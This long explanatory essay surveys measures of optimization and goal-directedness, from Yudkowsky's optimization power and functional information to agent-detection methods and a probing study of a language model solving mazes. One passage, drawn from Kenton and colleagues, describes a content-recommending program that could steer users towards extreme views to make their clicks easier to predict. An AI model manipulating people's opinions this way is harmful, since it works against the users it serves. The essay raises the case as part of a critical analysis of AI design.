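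The four historical cases are a reason not to set C near zero just because nobody can name a confounder. But they are a biased sample for estimating C, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Better estimates will have to come from studying lifeless worlds and from laboratory experiments that try to make each proposed biosignature without life. For phosphine, chemists did most of these experiments after the announcement, but they would have been more useful before it.

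## Measuring optimization from outcomes

Natural selection and engineers can both steer matter into arrangements that would almost never arise by chance. If researchers could measure this steering directly, they would not have to decide first whether its source was alive or used technology. The measures proposed so far compare an outcome, or the effort needed to reach it, with what would have happened without steering, so they too depend on a baseline.

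### Counting the outcomes that are as good or better

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure with two ingredients. One is an ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best. The other is a reference set, which contains all the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each would be without optimization. Then

optimization power = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one).

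Suppose someone wants as many switches on as possible on a panel of ten. The panel has 1,024 possible settings. If all ten switches are on, only one setting is that good, so the optimization power is 10 bits. If nine are on, eleven settings are at least as good, so the optimization power drops to 6.5 bits.

The table keeps all ten switches on but changes the ordering or the reference set.

| Assumption | Share of outcomes at least as good | Optimization power |
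|---|---|---|
| More switches on is better | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Only the first three switches matter | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| More switches off is better | All | 0 bits |
| Five switches are stuck on | 1 in 32 | 5 bits |
| Each switch also has a useless third position | 1 in 59,049 | 15.8 bits |
| Left alone, each switch is on 90 percent of the time | 35 percent | 1.5 bits |

To choose between these rows, an investigator has to know what the switches are for and how they behave when nobody touches them. The investigator would have to guess both for an unfamiliar object from another world.

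If the ordering is chosen after seeing the outcome, any outcome can be given the top score. For any sequence of 30 coin tosses, some ordering ranks that sequence first, for a score of 30 bits. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases that a good definition has to handle. Yudkowsky's answer is to suppose that an optimizer exists only if stating its goal and power makes the whole description of the observations shorter. Stating a random-looking sequence as a goal takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. "All heads" is a much shorter goal, but it is simpler still to say that the coin always lands heads, without giving it a goal. Goals become useful when we can predict where a system will end up, even after we interfere with it, but not the steps it will take.

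The score is also a poor measure of difficulty. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores lower, even though most programmers would find the task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try outputs at random. He thinks a measure of how impressive a solution is would have to be more complicated and take account of how humans search.

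Another reader imagined a machine whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads. It could score only about one bit, even if it vaporized the coin and then built a Dyson sphere to power its checks that the coin was gone. Astronomers might still detect the sphere's waste heat, which would be that of a whole star. Conversely, setting ten switches could decide the fate of a planet while releasing as little as 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat at 300 kelvin, the minimum under Landauer's bound.

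Yudkowsky suggests that the score can be used directly in Bayes' rule as evidence for an optimizer. But the score gives only the probability of an outcome at least this good without an optimizer, and the rule also needs the probability with one. As a reader objected, if any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

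### The same formula for molecules

Biochemists use the same formula for a different purpose. In 2003 Jack Szostak introduced functional information, a measure of how much information it takes to specify a molecule that does a particular job. He, Robert Hazen and two colleagues developed the idea in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They define it as

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ),

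where Eₓ is how well a configuration performs function x, and F(Eₓ) is the share of all possible configurations that perform it at least as well. The function takes the place of Yudkowsky's preference ordering.

The chapter illustrates this with ten-letter messages that would send a fire engine to roughly the right place, such as FIREONMAIN. Allowing for misspellings, its guess is that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would work, which gives about 37 bits (the chapter prints 36). If only one message worked, the score would be 47 bits, the maximum for ten letters.

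A molecule has functional information only for a stated function. An enzyme may score high for one reaction and close to zero for most others. If no configuration can perform the function, functional information is undefined, however intricate the configurations are.

Chemists have a better baseline than Yudkowsky's investigator because they can make random molecules and test them. In *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004) measured the information needed to specify eleven RNA structures that bind GTP, a small molecule found in cells. But such experiments can cover only part of the scale. Some studies start with about 10¹⁴ random RNA molecules, each 100 units long, out of roughly 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. The scale for molecules of that length runs to 200 bits, but a function much rarer than one in 10¹⁴ (47 bits) would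 probably not appear in the sample.

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a law of nature that functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. The paper counts simple persistence as a function, so the law covers stars and minerals as well as organisms. For example, the oldest minerals in the cosmos belong to about 20 kinds, and Earth now has more than 5,900 kinds. Heat, pressure and water kept producing new arrangements, and the stable ones lasted.

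Part of this law follows from the definition of functional information. If selection favours configurations that perform better, fewer possible configurations will match or beat the survivors, so the score will rise. The score can also rise because the number of possible configurations has grown, as when the useless third position raised the panel's score without improving its setting. Wong's team acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most complex evolving systems, since this requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs.

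### Returning after a disturbance

Turning off one switch on the panel and waiting might show whether somebody had set the switches or they were all stuck, which a photograph would not show. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) bases its definition of an optimizing system on this kind of test. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, called its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so after disturbances.

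One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

| | Ball in a valley | Ball in a valley with a robot | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Ball at the bottom | Ball at the bottom | Any full-grown shape |
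| Recovers from | A push | A push, or a barrier in the way | Loss of leaves or branches, even felling at the base |
| Fails after | Reshaping the ball into a cube | Damage to critical code in the robot | Damage that leaves no viable tree |
| Separate part that does the optimizing? | No | Yes, the robot | No |
| Can a microscopic change give it a new target? | No | Yes, a change to the robot's code | No, the DNA in all its cells would have to change |

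Flint regards all three as optimizing systems that differ in degree. The robot makes the system more robust because it can carry the ball over a barrier, but it also adds new ways to fail. The tree recovers from more kinds of damage than any machine, without anything one could call a central mind.

A satellite fails the test because it does not return to its old orbit after being pushed. Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a repeating cycle, but the first verdict is correct. A billiard table also fails, because moving one ball while the others are still rolling changes where they all come to rest.

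Flint's definition also avoids Daniel Filan's objection to some other definitions, that they would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. If a litre bottle takes up a thousandth of a sealed room, keeping one water molecule in the bottle rather than anywhere in the room is worth about 10 bits. Counting possible positions for all the water molecules would therefore give the cap a score of more than 10²⁶ bits. Flint's definition excludes the cap because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

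Flint's test is better than Yudkowsky's at separating steering from confinement, but systems driven only by gravity still pass it. *Defining optimization* calls this problem "boring optimization": almost any definition will include simple systems that settle into a stable state, although people study optimization because it seems unusual. Flint also doesn't specify how small the target must be compared with the basin. If we measured optimization by the ratio of their sizes, a ball that rolls to the lowest metre of a valley 1,024 metres wide would score 10 bits, the same as the ten switches.

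### The cost of a blind search

In Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, the measure is how much effort a system saves on its way to a goal. It is

K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search / cost of the system's own search).

The blind search is a random walk through the same possible states. Effort can be measured in steps or in physical units such as joules. A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in efficiency.

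On the panel, every switch starts in the off position, and each press reverses one switch. Someone who knows the goal needs 10 presses, while someone who presses at random needs about 1,187 on average, which gives K = 2.1. If each switch instead locks when it is turned on, random pressing takes only about 29 presses on average and K drops to 0.5, although the person who knows the goal does the same thing in both cases.

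Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the formula to an amoeba following a chemical signal and to a flatworm regenerating its head after exposure to barium. For the amoeba, they divide the cell's edge into about 500 patches and model where it extends its next bulge, a choice the cell makes about every 15 seconds. They report that even under conservative assumptions, such organisms search from 200 to 10²¹ times as efficiently as chance, so K ranges from about 2.3 to 21.

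Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K "is only as good as the null model", their term for the blind search. If the ball in the valley starts at the rim and rolls straight to the bottom, it travels 512 metres, whereas a random walk in one-metre steps would take 512², or about 262,000, steps. The ball therefore has K = 2.7, higher than the lowest biological estimate. Treating gravity as a constraint on the blind search as well would rule out uphill steps and make K = 0. But then somebody also has to decide which parts of an amoeba's chemistry are constraints and which are its search strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that problem spaces depend on the observer, and that at a small enough scale everything in a cell can look like "just physics".

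K also leaves out the resources used to acquire the ability, such as those a flatworm's ancestors used over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. It includes only the resources the flatworm uses to grow one head.

### The design inference

These measures cannot identify the source of optimization. The design inference is an attempt to do so from improbability, published in 1998 by William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that features of living things are evidence of a designer). Fakhouri (2025), in *Assembly Theory Provides a Measure of Specified Complexity*, explains the argument with a card game. Every hand of 13 cards has the same probability, about 1 in 6 × 10¹¹, but a dealer who gets all 13 spades arouses suspicion because that hand also fits an independent pattern, a hand that always wins. Dembski calls this combination of improbability and pattern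 specified complexity. One such hand might still be luck, since somebody would almost certainly get one if everyone on Earth played ten hands a day for a year. It would be hard to explain by chance if the same dealer got several in one year.

A later version of the theory gives the score as

SC(x) = −log₂ [r p(x) / ν(x)],

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x under some chance process and ν(x) is how well x fits the specification. The constant r must be at least the sum of ν over all outcomes, which prevents people from treating every outcome as special. If "all on" is the only special setting of the ten switches, r can be 1 and the score is 10 bits. If 16 settings are equally special, r must be at least 16 and the score is at most 6 bits. The chance process has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵇ of producing a score of b bits or more.

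That theorem is sound but applies only to the process described by p. If a process sets a hundred switches at random, "all on" has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰ and scores 100 bits. But if each switch locks when it is turned on, random pressing will turn them all on after about 519 presses. This second process is almost certain to produce the same pattern eventually, so the pattern's score is close to zero.

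Natural selection resembles the locks because random mutation supplies the variants and selection retains the useful ones. Showing that a protein is too improbable for a single random draw therefore does not show that it needed a designer. An advocate of design could fairly reply that the locks work only if each switch is useful by itself. If nothing locked until all hundred switches were on, random pressing would take about 10³⁰ presses. But then the argument depends on which intermediate forms of a protein work, which cannot be determined from the improbability of the final one. Fakhouri himself cites evidence that enzymes with a weak secondary activity can improve it through successive mutations. He also notes that Dembski and his co-author Winston Ewert tell users to consider the possible causes before calculating p. Following that advice for a protein requires a model of what selection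 can do.

### Where the information comes from

Fakhouri argues that assembly theory measures specified complexity under another name. A high assembly index indicates that an object is improbable, and a high copy number serves as the specification, because objects that many processes or people copy are presumably useful. For example, scholars and museums reproduce an ancient manuscript but not a random string of words.

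Fakhouri chooses ν and r to suit the assembly equation and finds that assembly then sets a lower limit on a specified-complexity score for proteins. This is a weaker result than showing that the two are identical. It also depends heavily on the reference set. For a protein with an assembly index of 100, he puts the probability of an undirected origin below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ if there are ten copies among the million proteins in one bacterium. With 10³⁰ copies among the 10⁴⁶ proteins that he estimates bacteria have ever contained, the upper limit is 10⁻³⁶. In an appendix, he acknowledges that a proper limit would have to reflect what an undirected process can do, and offers his own figure as a conjecture.

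Fakhouri's criticism of assembly theory as an explanation is stronger. If the exponent for selection in Sharma and colleagues' equation is 0.5, only 100 of 10,000 objects remain available for further building. He calculates that narrowing the choice this much takes 6.6 bits of information at each step. The equation does not specify which 100 objects remain or what process selects them, so it measures the strength of selection without explaining it.

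Fakhouri then suggests that the information may come from conscious agents, and that selection may be evidence of a selector. This doesn't follow, because the environment can also supply information. In the panel, the locks supply the information about which position to keep. In nature, it comes from whatever makes some variants leave more descendants, such as a drought that kills plants with shallow roots. *Evolution of biological complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) defines a genome's complexity as the amount of information it stores about its environment, and studies how this complexity evolves in populations of digital organisms. Selection can transfer such information to a genome without any organism knowing it.

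Fakhouri's argument is stronger for the origin of life, since natural selection requires something that already copies itself, and nobody knows how the first such system arose. But this is a gap in our knowledge of the baseline, and it would be evidence for a mind only if we had some reason to think a mind would have produced what we observe.

These measures can detect a departure from a particular baseline, such as random draws or a random walk. Natural selection departs from both because it builds on earlier successes. An eye and a camera that form equally sharp images would get the same score if both were scored with the same ordering and reference set, because the formula has no term for how either came about.

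## Telling agents from other systems by their behaviour

A measure of optimization can show that an outcome is improbably good, but not whether an agent brought it about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating something as an agent whenever doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires and chose its actions rationally. In what he called the physical stance, we instead predict a system from its make-up and the laws of physics.

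*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which would not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network mechanically would take a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

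### Eight moves east

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives its response to each input, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over all the devices.

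Suppose something on a 10-by-10 grid starts in the second column and moves east eight times, until it reaches the edge. An agent that wants to reach that last square, and makes the best move 90 percent of the time, would have a 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, chance of doing this. Something that moved at random in four directions would have a 0.25⁸ chance, or about 1 in 66,000. The moves therefore favour the agent over the random mover by about 28,000 to 1.

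That figure is too high, because the observer picked the goal after seeing where the thing went. If the observer instead gives each of the 100 squares an equal prior probability of being the goal, the advantage falls to about 280 to 1. The other 99 goals add little to it, since the eight moves together are much less likely under any of them.

But a device that moves east 90 percent of the time, whatever its surroundings, fits just as well as the goal-seeker. There are only four such devices, one for each direction, so the observer divides belief among 4 possibilities instead of 100. The odds therefore favour the device by about 25 to 1. Watching the same run again would not help, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

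An experimenter could tell them apart by putting a wall in the way. The goal-seeker should go round it, while the device should keep pushing against it. If the goal is an object, such as a piece of cheese, the experimenter could also move it to the west. If the system then moved west five times, the evidence would favour the goal-seeker by about 14 million to 1, assuming that the device's errors are spread evenly over the other three directions.

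### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a simulated triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices could respond only to the kind of square ahead and their own last move, but this still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. The odds in the table are calculated from the probabilities the team reports.

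| Movement | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | About 300 million to 1 |
| Turning at each wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent | About 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| Random | Device | About 12 to 1 |

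The inefficient route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because that balloon was much harder to reach by accident.

The result for the change of balloon depends on the team's decision to allow for agents that switch goals on the way. If agents must keep a single goal, the same path favours a device by about 10¹² to 1. The random path counts as a device only because the method has no third option. Classifiers that must label every sample as biological or lifeless have the same problem.

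The result can also depend on how much computing the observer can do. Orseau and colleagues consider an ideal observer who weights every possible device by the length of the shortest program that describes it. This observer could describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed-length program that computes the agent's best action. The evidence for an agent could then never exceed a fixed amount, however long the observer watched. Describing a system by its goals is most useful to observers who can't do that computation, and the researchers accept that their answer depends on the observer.

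### Changing what actions do

A device built to follow the smell of cheese would also turn west when the cheese moved. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They object that Orseau's method uses only what a system actually does, and so could attribute a purpose to something that fits its situation by luck. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

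Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 75 percent chance of going the way it chose and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese has a 90 percent chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time if it chooses right and 30 percent if it chooses left. Experimenters can change how often the mouse slips or how often the cheese is on the right, and let the mouse learn the new conditions over many trials. The table compares a mouse that wants cheese with two devices.

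| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Mouse that wants cheese | Device that steps towards the cheese's usual side | Device that always steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | Right | Right | Right |
| 75% | 10% | Left | Left | Right |
| 25% | 90% | Left | Right | Right |
| 25% | 10% | Right | Left | Right |

Moving the cheese exposes only the device that always steps right. The experimenters can expose the other device only by making the ice so slippery that it usually reverses the mouse's step.

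Similar changes can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If they make its steps have no effect, it will stop responding to where the cheese is.

Kenton's team built these tests into an algorithm that changes one variable at a time, holds the others fixed and records what responds. They prove that it finds the right agents and goals under five assumptions, including that agents make the best choice after every change and that experimenters can set the relations between variables as they like. Few animals or programs would satisfy the first of these, so a system that fails to adapt may still be an agent that learns slowly or didn't notice the change.

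The definition has some odd consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the process of training a program by trial and error is an agent, but the finished program, whose settings no longer change, generally isn't.

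By this reasoning, an evolving population would also pass the test if experimenters waited enough generations, although mutations do not occur because of their effects. The test detects adaptation to consequences but does not distinguish foresight from trial and error. A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed after training, but a tester can describe new conditions in the prompt and see whether its choices change.

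Kenton and colleagues also use the definition to check the design of AI systems. A program that recommends content may get more clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, because that makes them easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if designers train that model on past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the model, and the program would adapt its recommendations. Kenton's team concludes that such a program could still influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

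### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Kenton's algorithm gives a yes or no answer, and somebody first has to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the algorithm can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in an equivalent version without those labels. They propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares how well a goal predicts a system's actions with how well random guessing does.

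For each goal, they imagine a range of agents that pursue it with different degrees of reliability but are otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, such an agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and β sets the agent's reliability. Then

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/k)],

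where p_β is the probability that the imaginary agent gives to the action, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the decisions.

Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

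A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score is the average evidence per decision, so a hundred decisions at 0.19 would favour the goal over chance by roughly 200 million to 1.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several useful properties of the score. Doubling every utility leaves it the same, because a smaller β compensates. A system that acts at random scores zero, and so does any system with respect to a goal it can't influence. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's conditions, it must be at least as goal-directed towards those conditions as towards the outcome, so observers can look for goal-directedness without waiting a week. Less intuitively, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because failing so reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident.

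The team tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. A program has to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it one square too far. The team calculated one score for the goal the program was supposed to pursue and another for the best-fitting goal a neural network could find.

| Program | Score for the intended goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
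| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10 percent random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50 percent random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90 percent random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |

A larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is generally weaker evidence of a goal, much as in Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power. The score for the best goal stays high, though, because the optimal program heads for the nearest goal squares and so behaves as if only those squares were its goal.

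The table also shows two weaknesses. In the first row, the best goal found scores lower than the intended one. The intended goal should have been among the candidates, so the network must have failed to find the best one. MacDermott and colleagues describe the network's result as a lower bound. With 10 percent random moves, some other goal predicts the program's behaviour much better than the intended one, so a high score does not reliably identify the goal the designers intended.

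The score depends on the situations the system is in. A device that always steps right scores the maximum of 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but zero if the cheese is on a random side. MacDermott's team acknowledges this problem and suggests calculating the score under interventions like Kenton's.

The choice of which outcomes to measure matters just as much. Any fully predictable system gets the highest score if its own actions count as the goal, so measuring how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it produces would be uninformative. If the measured outcomes leave out what a system is aiming at, its score may be far too low.

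### Where experiments are possible

To calculate MEG, researchers must be able to try other behaviours in the same environment. Astronomers can rarely do this, so they have to rely on natural changes. If a Sun-like star brightened by 10 percent, dust at Earth's distance would warm from about 278 to 285 kelvin. A swarm at the same distance that stayed at 278 kelvin would be regulating its temperature. But a thermostat can regulate temperature without being an agent, and an unknown natural process might too.

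People who test AI systems can move the goal, block the path and run the same program thousands of times. They can also record what happens inside it.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, evaluated goal-directedness in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. At each step the model received a text map of an entire grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. The team made 10 grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model 10 times on each grid.

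The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids to 79 percent on the largest. It was 100 percent on open floors and 67 percent in the densest mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference, which is good evidence against a directional rule such as always moving east.

In other grids, the team varied whether the model needed a key to reach the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the team removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still collected it in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one containing a useless key, it took the key in 67 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned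 from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

Removing the door resembles Kenton's test because it changes what collecting the key achieves. The model mostly passed, since it always collected the key when it needed to and seldom collected it when it didn't. The 17 percent of runs in which it collected an unneeded key could reflect a weak goal of collecting keys or a habit learned in training, and the results don't show which.

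Mistakes are similarly ambiguous. A wrong move may show that the model is not pursuing the goal, or only that it is mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal's team therefore looked at the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes the text. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to work out from these numbers what was in each square. The better probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 percent of the squares. Its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were off by less than two squares on average.

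The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one. They take this to suggest that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On an open floor, two of the four directions are often equally good, so some mistakes will fit even an inaccurate map by chance. The real grids also explained the model's moves better than the decoded ones did, averaging 87 percent against 83 percent. When the researchers accepted any move that suited one of several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but accepting more positions also makes agreement easier.

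Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 66 percent of the time from activations recorded after the written reasoning, and 42 percent from those recorded before it. The earlier activations were better for sequences of five moves or more, although the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7 percent of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, but this is a low standard because routes often continue in one direction. The decoded maps also became less accurate during the reasoning, dropping from 75 to 60 percent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

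These results don't show that the decoded map guides the model's choices. To test that, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the map's symbols or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the map's symbols is much like showing the model a different map, so it reveals little about how the model uses the information.

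### Does the answer depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three goals can predict the same run.

A researcher could rule out some of these goals by feeding the mouse first or replacing the cheese with other food. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter who can choose the environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. But the result assumes that the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, which is unlikely to be true of language models. In practice, experiments shorten the list of possible goals without reducing it to one. A researcher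 can still tell a mouse from a stone without knowing the mouse's exact goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that seeks cheese in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random counts as optimal. Every behaviour in that grid has a MEG score of zero, and MacDermott's team interprets a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. This answer is sufficient because behaviour in a grid without cheese can't show whether the mouse wants cheese.

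When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective and still be hard to compute, like the exact assembly index of a large molecule.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks. They then used two kinds of probe to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned, and neither did better than chance. They conclude that networks can realize the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognize it. But the weights determine everything that such a network does, so if the two tasks require different behaviour, the weights must contain the difference in some form that these two kinds of probe could not find.

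Their deeper objection is that a score describes how well a system fits the researchers' model of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar conclusion from the theory of learning agents, on the grounds that properties other writers consider essential to agency each depend on a frame of reference. Kenton's team gives an example from a common design for learning programs, in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how good they will be. A detailed causal model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one, and both models are accurate.

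However, an answer that is relative to a frame isn't arbitrary. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, researchers who agree on the variables, goals and devices to consider will calculate the same score. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Such measures may be enough for predicting what an AI system will do next.

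### Looking for agency inside the system

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. They also consider outward behaviour unreliable, because the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck and a simple mechanism may imitate an agent. They propose examining how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes.

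| Class | What happens to the input | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The system passes it on, perhaps scaled up or down | R = αI + ε | Resistors, simple reflexes |
| II | A fixed rule transforms it, sometimes using memory | R = T[I] + ε | Electronic filters, circuit elements with memory |
| III | A rule transforms it, and the system's own activity changes the rule | T itself varies | Adaptive systems |

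Here I is the input, R the output, ε random noise, α a scaling factor independent of the input, and T a transformation. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that every Class III system is one.

The classes are less clear-cut than their formulas. The paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. By its definition, the input of a Class I system should be recoverable from the output, apart from noise. Knowing that the heating is on does not reveal the room's temperature, so both kinds of thermostat seem to belong in Class II.

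A more general problem is that a rule that changes by a fixed procedure can be rewritten as a fixed rule acting on a larger memory. A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, which suggests Class II, but earlier messages alter its later responses, which looks like Class III. Its class depends on whether the observer treats the conversation as part of the memory or part of the rule. Kagan's team wanted to avoid this kind of choice by an observer, which resembles the labelling problem in Kenton's algorithm.

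Kagan and colleagues are right that behaviour alone can't prove agency, because a device with enough stored responses could match an agent in any finite test. But such a device quickly becomes implausible as the test gets longer. If each step can present any of four inputs, a 20-step test has about a trillion possible sequences, and the device would need a suitable response to each. If testers make changes that nobody could have prepared the system for and it keeps adapting, its behaviour will be far simpler to predict by treating it as an agent than by assuming it has stored responses.
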